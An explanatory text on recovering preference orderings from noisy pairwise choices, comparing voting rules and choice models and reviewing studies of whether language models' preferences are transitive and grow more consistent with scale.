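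*p-Orderings* (Aazami and Bray, 2025) shows that Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs belong to one family. For each possible ranking, a rule in this family takes the margins of the preferences that the ranking reverses, raises each to a power p, and adds them up. It then selects the ranking with the smallest total. When p is 1, this is Kemeny's rule. As p approaches 0, every reversed preference counts the same, which gives Slater's rule. If no two margins are equal, every sufficiently large p gives the ranked pairs order.

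In this example, the family keeps X over H whenever

0.8^p > 5 × 0.2^p, or 4^p > 5,

which means whenever p is above about 1.16. The exponent works like an exchange rate between strong and weak preferences. A preference with four times the margin of another is worth four of them when p is 1, and 16 when p is 2. Like ranked pairs, Beat Path, a voting rule that *The River Method* (2025) describes, never lets weak preferences add up to outweigh a stronger one. It compares the strongest chain of preferences in each direction and judges a chain by its weakest link, so it also returns Ys, X, H.

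Aazami and Bray prove that powers of the margin are the only continuous weights that never decrease as the margin grows and that respect changes of scale, so that ten identical copies of every ballot give the same ranking as one. These conditions are reasonable, but they don't determine the exponent p, so anyone repairing the agent's preferences still has to decide how many weak preferences are worth one strong one.

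The number of weak preferences may be arbitrary. Suppose the five Ys are the same holiday, sold by five travel agents. If the researcher had listed it only once, Kemeny's rule would have reversed the preference for H over Y, at a penalty of 0.20, and ranked H last. The same happens with two or three copies. With four there is a tie, and with five H ranks first. Aazami and Bray note that copies of this kind can change the ranking under Kemeny's rule but not under ranked pairs. They can also change the order of Bradley–Terry scores, which put X above H when there is one Y and below H when there are two.

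### When there are only 20 trials

So far the choice probabilities have been exact, but a researcher has to estimate them. If an agent's true rate of picking tea over coffee is 0.55, tea will get the majority in about 59% of 20-trial experiments, coffee will get it in about 25%, and the two will tie in about 16%. The researcher would need roughly 270 trials to get a majority for tea 95% of the time.

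The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the distance from an even split, so a true rate of 0.525 would take about four times as many. Guarantees that a method will recover the true order therefore often assume a minimum distance. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes results that require every higher-ranked option to beat every lower-ranked one with probability at least one half plus some fixed amount.

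Noise can also produce cycles. Suppose an agent's true ranking is A, B, C and it picks the better option 55% of the time in every pair. With 20 trials per pair, its majority choices form a cycle about 12% of the time. They match the true ranking in all three pairs only about 21% of the time.

Slater's rule is very vulnerable to such errors because it treats a majority of 11 to 9 like one of 20 to 0. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs are less vulnerable because they take the size of each majority into account. When coffee wrongly leads tea, the score is 11 to 9 or 12 to 8 about three-quarters of the time, so the false majority will usually lose to any firmer preference that conflicts with it.

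The Bradley–Terry model protects weak preferences by pooling results across pairs. Suppose the agent also compares both tea and coffee with eight other drinks whose utilities lie halfway between theirs, again with 20 trials per pair. Tea does slightly better than coffee against these drinks, which counts in its favor and lowers the chance that the model ranks coffee above tea from 25% to about 15%. Pooling helps only if the agent judges all the drinks on the same scale.

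The methods also make different kinds of errors. If a researcher tests the three-option example agent 20 times per pair, the Kemeny ranking is usually A, B, C. But about a fifth of the time, the observed majority for C over A is larger than the one for B over C, and C moves from last place to first. The Bradley–Terry model typically errs by swapping two options with similar scores. It reverses its order of B and C about 30% of the time, but it puts A first more than 90% of the time.

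In about another tenth of samples, the two weaker majorities are equal, so A, B, C and C, A, B are both Kemeny rankings. Atkinson and colleagues criticize Kemeny's method for returning contradictory solutions like these. Apesteguia and Ballester show that almost all possible data have a unique best ranking, but their result assumes that frequencies can take any value. With 20 trials, a count can take only 21 values, so ties are common.

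A ranking also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The Bradley–Terry estimate is 0.20 whether someone chooses tea 11 times in 20 or 1,100 times in 2,000, but its standard error is 0.45 in the first case and 0.045 in the second. Reporting the standard errors at least shows which preferences may be due to chance.

### A small difference that the agent never misses

A person offered $101 or $100 will almost always take the $101, although the extra dollar hardly matters. Suppose an agent picks $101 over $100, $100 over $50 and $101 over $50, each 99% of the time. The win totals for $101, $100 and $50 are then 1.98, 1.00 and 0.02. By symmetry, the Bradley–Terry model puts the utility of $100 exactly halfway between the utilities of $50 and $101.

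If we treat these scores as a cardinal utility function, the agent should be indifferent between a certain $100 and a coin toss for $101 or $50, which is absurd for almost anyone. The error comes from treating how reliably the agent chooses one option over another as a measure of how strongly it prefers that option. Least squares on log-odds has the same problem, while the ranking methods avoid it by returning only the order.

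The problem also shows up in real choices. He and Natenzon report an experiment in which Soltani, De Martino and Camerer offered gambles to 21 Caltech undergraduates. For each student, the experimenters adjusted a high-risk gamble and a low-risk gamble until the student was about equally likely to pick either. They then added a third gamble that was clearly better than the low-risk one. Students picked it over the low-risk gamble 95% of the time, but over the high-risk gamble only 78%.

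Since the original two gambles were equally attractive, a score model should give the new one the same advantage over both. Bradley–Terry, fitted to these three rates with equal weights, predicts that students will pick the new gamble over the low-risk one 88% of the time and over the high-risk one 85% of the time. It also predicts that they will pick the high-risk gamble over the low-risk one 57% of the time, although the experimenters had adjusted the two to be even. The model gives the low-risk gamble a lower score because that gamble is easy to compare with a better one.

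The same effect can reverse a preference. Suppose someone is choosing among a trip to Paris, the same trip with a $1 bonus, and a trip to Rome. She picks Paris with the bonus over plain Paris 99% of the time, plain Paris over Rome 60%, and Rome over Paris with the bonus 55%. Kemeny's rule reverses only the last of these preferences, which seems right, because an extra dollar can't make a trip worse. Bradley–Terry also reverses her preference for plain Paris over Rome, with a fitted probability of 0.62 that she picks Rome, because plain Paris almost always loses to the same trip with an extra dollar.

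He and Natenzon study a class of models that avoids this by dividing the difference in utility by a distance between the options:

p(A over B) = F( (u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B) ),

where F is an increasing function that turns strength of preference into a probability. As with the two bicycles in Thurstone's full formula, which belongs to this class, a short distance can turn a tiny difference in utility into a nearly certain choice. He and Natenzon prove that these models have exactly one testable implication: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C more often than the smaller of those two rates (or all three rates must be equal). The example agent's cycle fails this test, so adding a distance doesn't explain it.

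A model with a free distance for every pair would be hard to use, because a short distance could explain almost any reliable choice. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, instead calculate the distance from the options' features, based on the idea that tradeoffs make comparisons difficult. A phone plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one at $10.95 and $4.45, since it costs five cents more a month but saves a dollar per gigabyte. A plan at $32 and $1.60 is much harder to compare with either. Comparison is easiest when one option is at least as good in every respect, as with $101 and $100.

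They tested this on choices between goods whose values the experimenters had set, between lotteries, and between payments at different times. When people faced the same problem again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently on problems with the most severe tradeoffs than on those with the mildest. Closeness in value could not fully explain the difference. A method that drops the least reliable preference in a cycle will therefore tend to drop preferences that involve hard tradeoffs.

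### What choice rates reveal without assumptions about noise

Economists face the same problem when they try to infer utility from noisy choices. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) restate the known result that, without an assumption about the noise, choice probabilities can't establish which option has the higher average utility. An agent could choose one option 90% of the time even though the other is better on average, if the other was vastly better on the rare occasions the agent chose it.

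They give an example with a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing. The alternative is a certain payment of 1. The agent values an amount m at m^α, where α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next. It prefers the certain payment whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. On those occasions the certain payment is better by at most 0.83, but on the others the lottery can be better by as much as 2.31. The lottery's average utility is higher by 0.05, although the agent usually rejects it. (These averages depend on how one scales utility as the agent's attitude to risk changes, and choices don't determine that either.)

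The difficulty disappears if the noise is symmetric, because the option that wins more often must then have the higher average utility. Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models both assume symmetric noise. But symmetric noise around fixed utilities cannot produce a cycle in choice probabilities, so if the example agent has fixed average utilities, its noise must be asymmetric.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose using response times to fill the gap. People tend to choose faster when the difference in utility is larger, so slow choices of C and fast choices of A would suggest that C's utility is usually a little higher, while A's is sometimes much higher. C passes their test for a preference over A if, for every time limit, the agent is at least as likely to have picked C within that limit as to have picked A. If C passes, its average utility is at least as high as A's, whatever the shape of the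 noise.

This test could show which preference in a cycle to give up. At most two of the example agent's three preferences can pass it. If A over B and B over C pass, then by transitivity A has a higher average utility than C, and the 60% majority for C was misleading. We would then give up C over A because of evidence about utility, whereas Kemeny's rule gives it up because it has the smallest margin. The test could instead show that one of the larger majorities was misleading.

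Response times are less useful for measuring how much someone prefers one option to another. People choose $101 over $100 quickly and reliably, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that people can choose quickly and accurately between options with similar utilities when one is obviously better.

The predictions also depend on where the model puts the noise. The usual approach adds random noise to each option's utility. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) instead recommends a random parameter model, in which the agent's attitude to risk varies but the agent chooses without error. Since more money is better under any attitude to risk, this model predicts that the agent will always take $101 over $100, so we can't tell from this choice how much the agent prefers the extra dollar. The model also predicts that nobody will ever pick a gamble that is worse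 in every respect, but the Caltech students did so about 5% of the time. And since the agent follows a consistent ranking on each occasion, the model can't produce the example agent's cycle.

The standard model with logistic noise can also make a more risk-averse agent more likely to gamble. Apesteguia and Ballester consider a choice between a certain $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. As risk aversion increases, the model's probability of choosing the gamble first falls, as it should, but then rises. This happens because the usual utility formula gives the two options very similar utilities at high levels of risk aversion, so the noise largely determines the choice. A choice probability near one half could therefore come from an agent that finds the options about equally good or from one that is extremely averse to risk.

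The two models give different utilities for the same people. In data from 253 subjects, the usual model estimated average risk aversion at 0.66 and the random parameter model at 0.75. For the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Both models fit a utility function to the same choices, so the gap comes entirely from their assumptions about noise.

### Choosing after the fit

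An agent can use fitted utilities to choose in two main ways. A maximizing agent always takes the option with the higher utility, while a sampling agent picks each option with the probability that the model predicts. The agent that prefers tea to coffee 55% of the time would always choose tea if it maximized, but would still choose it only 55% of the time if it sampled.

The maximizing agent ignores the fluctuations in a random utility model and acts only on the averages, so it treats a 0.55 preference the same as a 0.99 one. In the three-option example, the fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts that the agent will pick C over B about 53% of the time. The maximizing agent always picks C over B, although the original agent picked B over C 70% of the time.

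The logit model that Apesteguia and Ballester discuss also allows intermediate policies, because it includes a precision parameter that multiplies every difference in utility. Multiplying by 5 turns a choice probability of 0.55 into 0.73, and multiplying by 20 turns it into 0.98. The order of the options stays the same, so two agents with the same ranking can behave very differently.

Sampling preserves some of the inconsistency along with the noise. If the original example agent chooses once from each pair, its three choices form a cycle about 39% of the time. The choices of an agent that samples from the fitted Bradley–Terry model form a cycle about 23% of the time. A maximizing agent's choices never do, so it is the only one of the three that is always safe from a money pump.

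Maximizing also looks better if we judge a method by how many individual choices it predicts correctly. If the agent chooses tea over coffee 55% of the time, a method that always guesses tea is right in 55% of cases, while one that randomly guesses tea 55% of the time is right in only 50.5%. A researcher using this measure would therefore favor the model in which the agent never wants coffee.

How much maximizing loses depends on why the agent sometimes picks coffee. If it does so by mistake, maximizing corrects the mistake. If it wants coffee on cold mornings, maximizing means it never gets coffee, while sampling gives it coffee as often as before but on random mornings rather than cold ones.

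## Are the inconsistencies noise around a single ordering?

If an agent has one ordering and departs from it only by mistake, a fitted utility function can recover that ordering. If the agent switches between several orderings, a single fit averages them, and the average may be an ordering that the agent never follows. If the agent has no consistent ordering at any moment, fitting a utility function produces an ordering that wasn't there before.

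These cases put different limits on choice probabilities. An agent with one ordering that errs less than half the time in every pair must satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. If the same noise affects every option, it must also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. An agent that draws a transitive ordering afresh for each choice can violate both, but it must satisfy the triangle inequality for any three options, whichever way we label them:

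p(A over B) + p(B over C) − p(A over C) ≤ 1.

| p(A over B), p(B over C), p(A over C) | Strong transitivity | Weak transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.85 | holds | holds | holds |
| 0.92, 0.63, 0.74 | fails | holds | holds |
| 1.00, 1.00, 0.50 | fails | holds | fails |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 | fails | fails | holds |
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 (the example agent) | fails | fails | fails |

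The second row comes from a Thurstonian model in which A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. C's utility varies so much that C beats A about a quarter of the time. Strong transitivity fails, but the agent has a single ordering and no majority cycle. So a failure of strong transitivity does not show that an agent has no single ordering. A majority cycle is much better evidence of that, because unequal variances cannot produce one.

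### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 Amos Tversky published an experiment with five gambles designed to make people's preferences run in a circle. In 2007 dollars, the gambles range from a 7/24 chance of winning $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $22.40, in steps of 1/24 and $1.40. Someone comparing two neighboring gambles may ignore the small difference in probability and choose the bigger prize. Comparing the first gamble with the last, the same person notices the larger difference in probability and chooses the better odds. They therefore prefer each gamble to the next, but the last to the first. This rule for choosing is called a lexicographic semi-order, and Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) tested for the pattern it produces in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*. A person who follows the rule makes no mistakes and never changes their mind, so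 there is no underlying ordering to recover.

Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most prone to such cycles, and offered them each pair of gambles 20 times. He counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, and concluded from the resulting cycles that some people's preferences are intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues object that these people may have switched between transitive orderings, as the thesis adviser did. They tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequality instead. Six of the eight people violated it, but chance could easily explain five of those six cases.

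Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening, using three sets of five gambles. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, two violated the inequality significantly, and both came from the same student. The test was fairly demanding. When they simulated agents that no mixture of orderings could describe, it detected 77% of them.

However, a person whose preferences are never transitive can still pass the test. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) imagines someone who chooses between three pairs of options in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds the person picks A over B, B over C and C over A. In the other 34 the person makes the opposite choice in every pair. Every round is a cycle, yet the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.34, which satisfy the triangle inequality. Birnbaum therefore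 wants researchers to analyze whole rounds rather than separate pairs, although he agrees that the existing evidence against transitivity is underwhelming.

Ranyard and Taylor are more sympathetic to Tversky in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*. They reviewed six replications of his task and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in a predictable way. This doesn't contradict Regenwetter and colleagues, since a mixture of orderings can violate weak stochastic transitivity too. But Tversky's rule predicts the direction of the cycle, which a mixture allows without predicting.

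### Seven language models

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether the same explanation works for language models. They tested seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks:

- which of two US cities has the larger population
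- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life
- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, using cases from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about self-driving cars.

The experiment controlled for several known biases. It presented each pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions, two of which gave the model a role, such as professional comedian. It labeled the items with random letters, so a bias toward the letter A could not favor any particular item. The model answered each version several times.

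Chawla and colleagues ranked the items in each task by their average win rate. For every three items A, B and C in that order, they measured how far p(A over C) fell short of the larger of p(A over B) and p(B over C), counting zero if it did not fall short. The average shortfall measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Some shortfall will appear by chance, so they compared the average with simulated data from an agent with a single scale. In the simulations, the probability of choosing one item over another depended only on the gap between their average win rates. The curve relating probability to gap could take any shape, as long as a wider gap never made the stronger item less likely to win.

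The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. They were still larger when Chawla and colleagues analyzed each combination of wording and order separately, so pooling different prompts cannot explain the difference. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine.

These results rule out a single ordering with equal noise, but they do not rule out a single ordering altogether. Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity, but this is true only if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. The Thurstonian agent in the second row of the table falls short of strong transitivity by 0.18, far more than any of the averages they report. They also list the Thurstonian model from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues)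 among those that their test challenges, but that model gives each outcome its own variance, so it can also violate strong transitivity.

Some triples are harder to attribute to noise. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If that cycle is not due to sampling error, no Thurstonian model can reproduce it. The average shortfall does not distinguish such cycles from milder violations.

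### Fitting several orderings at once

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model behaves as if it had several orderings and drew one for each answer. They compare this to a parliament whose members each vote consistently but disagree with each other. They make no claim about the model's internal workings.

Their mixture Bradley–Terry model has up to five components, each with its own scores. For each choice, it first draws component k with probability π(k). With probability α(k) it then tosses a fair coin, and otherwise it follows the component's Bradley–Terry scores. The overall choice probability is

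p(A over B) = Σ π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × p(A over B in component k) ],

where the sum runs over the components. The coin toss is there because language models often decline to choose in difficult cases, or announce that they are picking at random.

The fit also estimates the weights π(k), using a prior that favors a small number of components. Chawla and colleagues summarize the weights as an effective number of orderings, the exponential of −Σ π(k) log π(k). Two orderings count as 2 if they are equally common, and as about 1.4 if their weights are 90% and 10%. The table gives the results, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

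| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

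Some of these orderings don't look like values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver third in two components, with weights of 29% and 12%, and 41st in its dominant one. Denver is the 19th largest US city. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. A repair has no reason to preserve both rankings of Denver, but two moral outlooks might each deserve to be kept.

The best evidence for the mixture is its ability to predict held-out choices. Chawla and colleagues fitted the model to four-fifths of the pairs and predicted the rest, then repeated this until they had predicted every pair. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without coin tosses. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine. For jokes and populations they were small or absent, even though the effective number of orderings in OLMo's answers about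 populations was nearly five.

The mixture also leaves some of the original violations unexplained. OLMo's choices about half-lives had one of the largest excess shortfalls, 0.077, yet the fit produced only one ordering for them. A single Bradley–Terry component with coin tosses always satisfies strong transitivity, so the fitted model predicts no real violations there. DeepSeek-R1's choices on the same task had a much smaller excess, 0.021, and the fit produced four orderings. Unequal noise might explain OLMo's violations, but Chawla and colleagues did not compare the mixture with a single ordering whose noise varies by item. They acknowledge that their method cannot separate several orderings from noise correlated across items.

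The data also don't show how long an ordering lasts. Each prompt contains one comparison, so a model could draw a new ordering for every answer. There would be stronger evidence for rival outlooks if a model that protected the child in one dilemma also followed the matching ordering in the next ten. Testing this would require several comparisons in one conversation, much as Birnbaum recommends analyzing whole rounds.

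### What a single fit does to the smaller orderings

Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine and found three components. The largest (59% weight) favors children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second (26%) favors law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, over children and pregnant women. The third (15%) has little in common with the first. Because the answers came from many people, the components may largely reflect disagreement between people rather than individuals changing their minds.

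Suppose the car must hit either an executive or a child. To put invented numbers on it, say that the largest component picks the executive 90% of the time, the next one 10% and the last one 50%. Overall, the executive is the choice in

0.59 × 0.90 + 0.26 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.63

of cases. A single fit treats this as a mild preference for sparing the child. It would return the same number for a population in which everyone felt mildly that way, although here most people feel strongly and a quarter feel strongly the opposite. If an AI system then always acts on the fitted preference, the 26% never get their way.

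The smaller orderings can also distort the result without ever winning. Suppose 59% of choices follow the order A, B, C, 26% follow B, C, A, and 15% follow C, B, A. Then

p(A over B) = 0.59, p(B over C) = 0.85, p(A over C) = 0.59.

Kemeny's rule returns the majority's order (A, B, C), and its output doesn't show that the other two orders exist. The win totals are 1.18 for A, 1.26 for B and 0.56 for C, so Bradley–Terry returns an order that none of the three groups holds (B, A, C).

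Comparing two agents by their fitted rankings is risky for the same reason. Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS have similar overall rankings on the Moral Machine, but some of their components disagree. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS have dissimilar overall rankings, but some of their components agree.

### A test that finds little sign of mixtures

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, reached a different conclusion about five widely used models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. They asked each model which of two acts is morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as physical care (a woman throws her cat across the room) or authority (a girl takes the car after her curfew). They tested all 21 pairs of principles with six sets of examples, ranging from more to less severe, and presented each pair in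 both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets in all.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol before it produces one. Wasson and colleagues read the choice probabilities directly from those assigned to "1" and "2", rather than estimating them from repeated answers. This removes sampling error but captures only the model's immediate answer, so all five models ran without step-by-step reasoning.

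In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the majority choices followed a single order. That is far more than chance would produce, since only 0.24% of possible patterns of 21 preferences are transitive. But every choice agreed with the order at least 90% of the time in only eight sets (13%), and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

A mixture of orderings could reproduce the probabilities in only 13 sets (22%). All 13 also fit a single ordering, so no set needed a mixture to explain it. Another 23 fit a single ordering but no mixture, like the third row of the first table, where an agent prefers A to B and B to C with certainty but is undecided between A and C. The remaining 24 fit neither.

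This means that for 47 of the 60 sets, no random utility model can exactly reproduce the choice probabilities. Any random draw of utilities puts the options in some order, so Bradley–Terry models, Thurstonian models with any variances, and the mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose all count as mixtures of orderings here. However, there is no sampling error to allow for, so a set fails the test even if its probabilities miss by only a small amount. A model that fails could still predict most choices well.

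The two papers differ in several other ways that make their results hard to compare.

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Options per task | 50 | 7 |
| Source of choice probabilities | repeated answers | probabilities of the first symbol |
| Reasoning before the answer | in some models | in none |
| Condition for a single ordering | strong transitivity | weak transitivity |
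| Test of several orderings | better prediction than one ordering | exact fit |
| Wording and order | pooled for the mixture fit | orders kept separate, one wording |

Chawla and colleagues use "random utility" to mean one fixed set of scores plus equal noise, the hypothesis they reject in favor of several orderings. Wasson and colleagues use the term for a model with several orderings. An abstract that rejects random utility models for language models could therefore support either side.

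The two papers disagree about single orderings mostly because they define them differently. An agent with one ordering and uneven noise fails the strong condition but passes the weak one, so one paper would count it as evidence against a single ordering and the other as evidence for one. On the evidence so far, one ordering with uneven noise seems to describe many sets of choices reasonably well, but not the 24 that fit neither hypothesis.

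### How averaging can create an ordering

Wasson and colleagues found much more consistency when they averaged each model's 12 sets. The averages for four of the five models fit both a single order and a mixture. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do. But for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged order matched none of the orders in the model's own sets. Gemini's average fit a mixture even though none of its 12 sets did.

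This can happen because averaging can bring choice probabilities into the range that mixtures allow but never takes them out of it. Averaging can also do the reverse and create a cycle. Suppose an agent has choice probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.90 for A over B, B over C and A over C under one prompt, and 0.20, 0.90 and 0 under another. The agent follows the order A, B, C under the first prompt and B, C, A under the second. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle.

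Chawla and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their test of strong transitivity within each wording and order, but they fitted the mixture to choices pooled over all the prompts. If a model judges jokes differently when told that it is a professional comedian, the two sets of standards could show up as two orderings. Anyone repairing the model's preferences would first need to know which orderings are the model's own and which result from the prompt.

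### When a model always picks the first option

Wasson and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two acts in each pair changed a model's ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set of examples, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven kinds of violation, but ranked them second from last after the swap.

Position bias can look like a perfectly consistent ranking. If a researcher draws pairs of options from a list and always shows the earlier one first, an agent that always picks the first option shown will reproduce the list's order exactly. Its choices will be transitive and decisive, but they won't reflect any preference among the options. Swapping the order within every pair exposes the problem, because the ranking will reverse too.

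Mazeika and colleagues, who fit Thurstonian utilities to language models' choices between hypothetical outcomes, interpret position bias as a way of expressing indifference. They asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, allowing only the answers "A" and "B", and it answered "A" whichever option came first. With $10,000 instead, it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. GPT-4o therefore seems to default to "A" only when neither option is clearly better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to default to "B".

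On this interpretation, researchers should ask each question in both orders and average the answers. An agent that always answers "A" then gets a choice probability of 0.50, which a utility model treats as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out preferences across a wide range of models, and they regard this as strong evidence for their view.

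If an agent picks whichever option comes first, that is good evidence that its position bias carries little information about the options. But it doesn't show that the agent is indifferent, because averaging over the two orders can also hide a weak preference. Suppose an agent slightly prefers the car and would pick it 62% of the time if position had no effect (log-odds of 0.5). Suppose it also has a strong bias toward the first option, which shifts the log-odds by 5. The agent then picks the car 99.6% of the time when it comes first (log-odds of 5.5) and 1.1% of the time when it comes second (log-odds of −4.5). The average is 50.3%, which is almost indistinguishable from indifference. With ten trials in each order, as Mazeika and colleagues used, this agent would most likely answer "A" all 20 times, as would an indifferent agent with the same position bias.

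Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover the preference, since the average of 5.5 and −4.5 is 0.5. Twenty answers are too few to estimate the log-odds, but the probabilities that Wasson and colleagues read directly from the models would be precise enough. The calculation assumes that the effect of position is equally strong in both orders.

An easier check is to change the sum in small steps. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should take the car over $2,900 and take $3,100 over the car. If it kept answering "A" at both sums, its choice at $3,000 would look less like indifference. Either it cannot compare the options precisely, like the child with the bicycle and the pony, or its position bias is hiding a preference. Researchers could also let the model say that it has no preference. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend this for people,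 because forcing them to choose between options they find about equally good can produce cycles by chance.

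## Do AI systems' preferences become more consistent as models grow?

By most measures researchers have tried, more capable language models choose more consistently. Their choices form fewer cycles, and a fitted utility function predicts them better. But part of this trend may come from position bias. On a stricter test, GPT-5.4 was less consistent than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Letting a model reason before it answers may improve consistency more than making it larger.

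"Growth" here mostly means higher scores on tests of ability. Many developers keep the size of their models secret, so researchers usually compare consistency with these scores instead.

### Five hundred outcomes

The main evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or global poverty falling by 10%. They asked 18 open-weight and five proprietary models to choose between two outcomes at a time, presenting each pair ten times in each order. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and range from Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

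Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to test 20 times each, so the researchers tested about 9,000. They started with random pairs and fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome its own average utility and variance. They then picked the next batch from pairs whose average utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, fitted the model again, and repeated. This concentrated the questions on pairs whose answers were least predictable. They measured how well the utilities predicted choices on a separate set of random pairs.

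The fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's majority choice in 92.0% of these held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answers at random. Across models, this accuracy correlates at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. Other measures of consistency show similar trends.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 0.76 |
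| Average confidence | 0.87 |
| Cycle probability (logarithm) | −0.79 |
| Error in valuing lotteries with stated odds | −0.87 |
| Error in valuing lotteries with unstated odds | −0.68 |
| Free answers that match the highest fitted utility | 0.87 |

Average confidence is the share of trials in which a model gives its more common answer, averaged over pairs. For the lotteries, Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its possible results. When the odds were unstated, the model had to estimate them itself, for instance each candidate's chance of winning an election. For the free answers, they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time.

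The researchers also trained simple linear models to predict each outcome's utility from a language model's internal activations. The predictions were close to chance for small models but nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities for large ones. GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos to them, or placed them after long passages of code.

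These correlations can't show that size itself makes preferences more consistent. The models come from a few families, and a newer family may differ from an older one in its training data and methods as well as its size.

### How rare are the cycles?

Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and measured how often the preferences among them formed a cycle. According to the paper, this happens less than 1% of the time in the largest models. The exact figures are logarithms, −1.61 for GPT-4o and −0.484 for random answers. In base 10, which the graph uses, these correspond to rates of about 2.5% and 33%. Natural logarithms would make no sense, because random answers would then form a cycle 62% of the time.

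The 33% is still odd, because with 500 options and no ties, at most just over 25% of triples can be cycles. An agent that flips a coin for each of the three pairs in a triple already produces cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible results are cycles. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with w wins beats w(w − 1)/2 pairs of rivals, so adding up this number over all options gives the number of triples without a cycle. That sum is smallest, and the number of cycles therefore largest, when the options win as close to equally often as possible.

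The published paper refers to an appendix for the details of the measure, but that appendix discusses the study's limitations. Ties may explain the discrepancy. Twenty coin flips split evenly about 18% of the time, and counting some even splits as links in a cycle would raise the rate. If so, ties also affect the trend, because a model that answers "A" in both orders of the options produces an exact tie, and this position bias becomes rarer as models become more capable.

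Even a rate of 1% leaves plenty of cycles, since 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples and 1% of them is 207,000.

A lower cycle rate doesn't have to mean that a model has acquired a new ordering. Suppose an agent has the fixed order A, B, C, and its recorded preference is wrong with probability e in each pair. It forms a cycle if only the preference between A and C is wrong, or if the other two are wrong and that one is right. The probability is

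(1 − e)² × e + e² × (1 − e) = e(1 − e).

If an agent has a fixed order of preference but gets each pair wrong 10% of the time, its choices among three options form a cycle 9% of the time. GPT-4o's cycle rate of 2.5% is what we would expect if such an agent got one pair in 40 wrong. So cycles can become rarer simply because an agent makes fewer errors about an order it already had.

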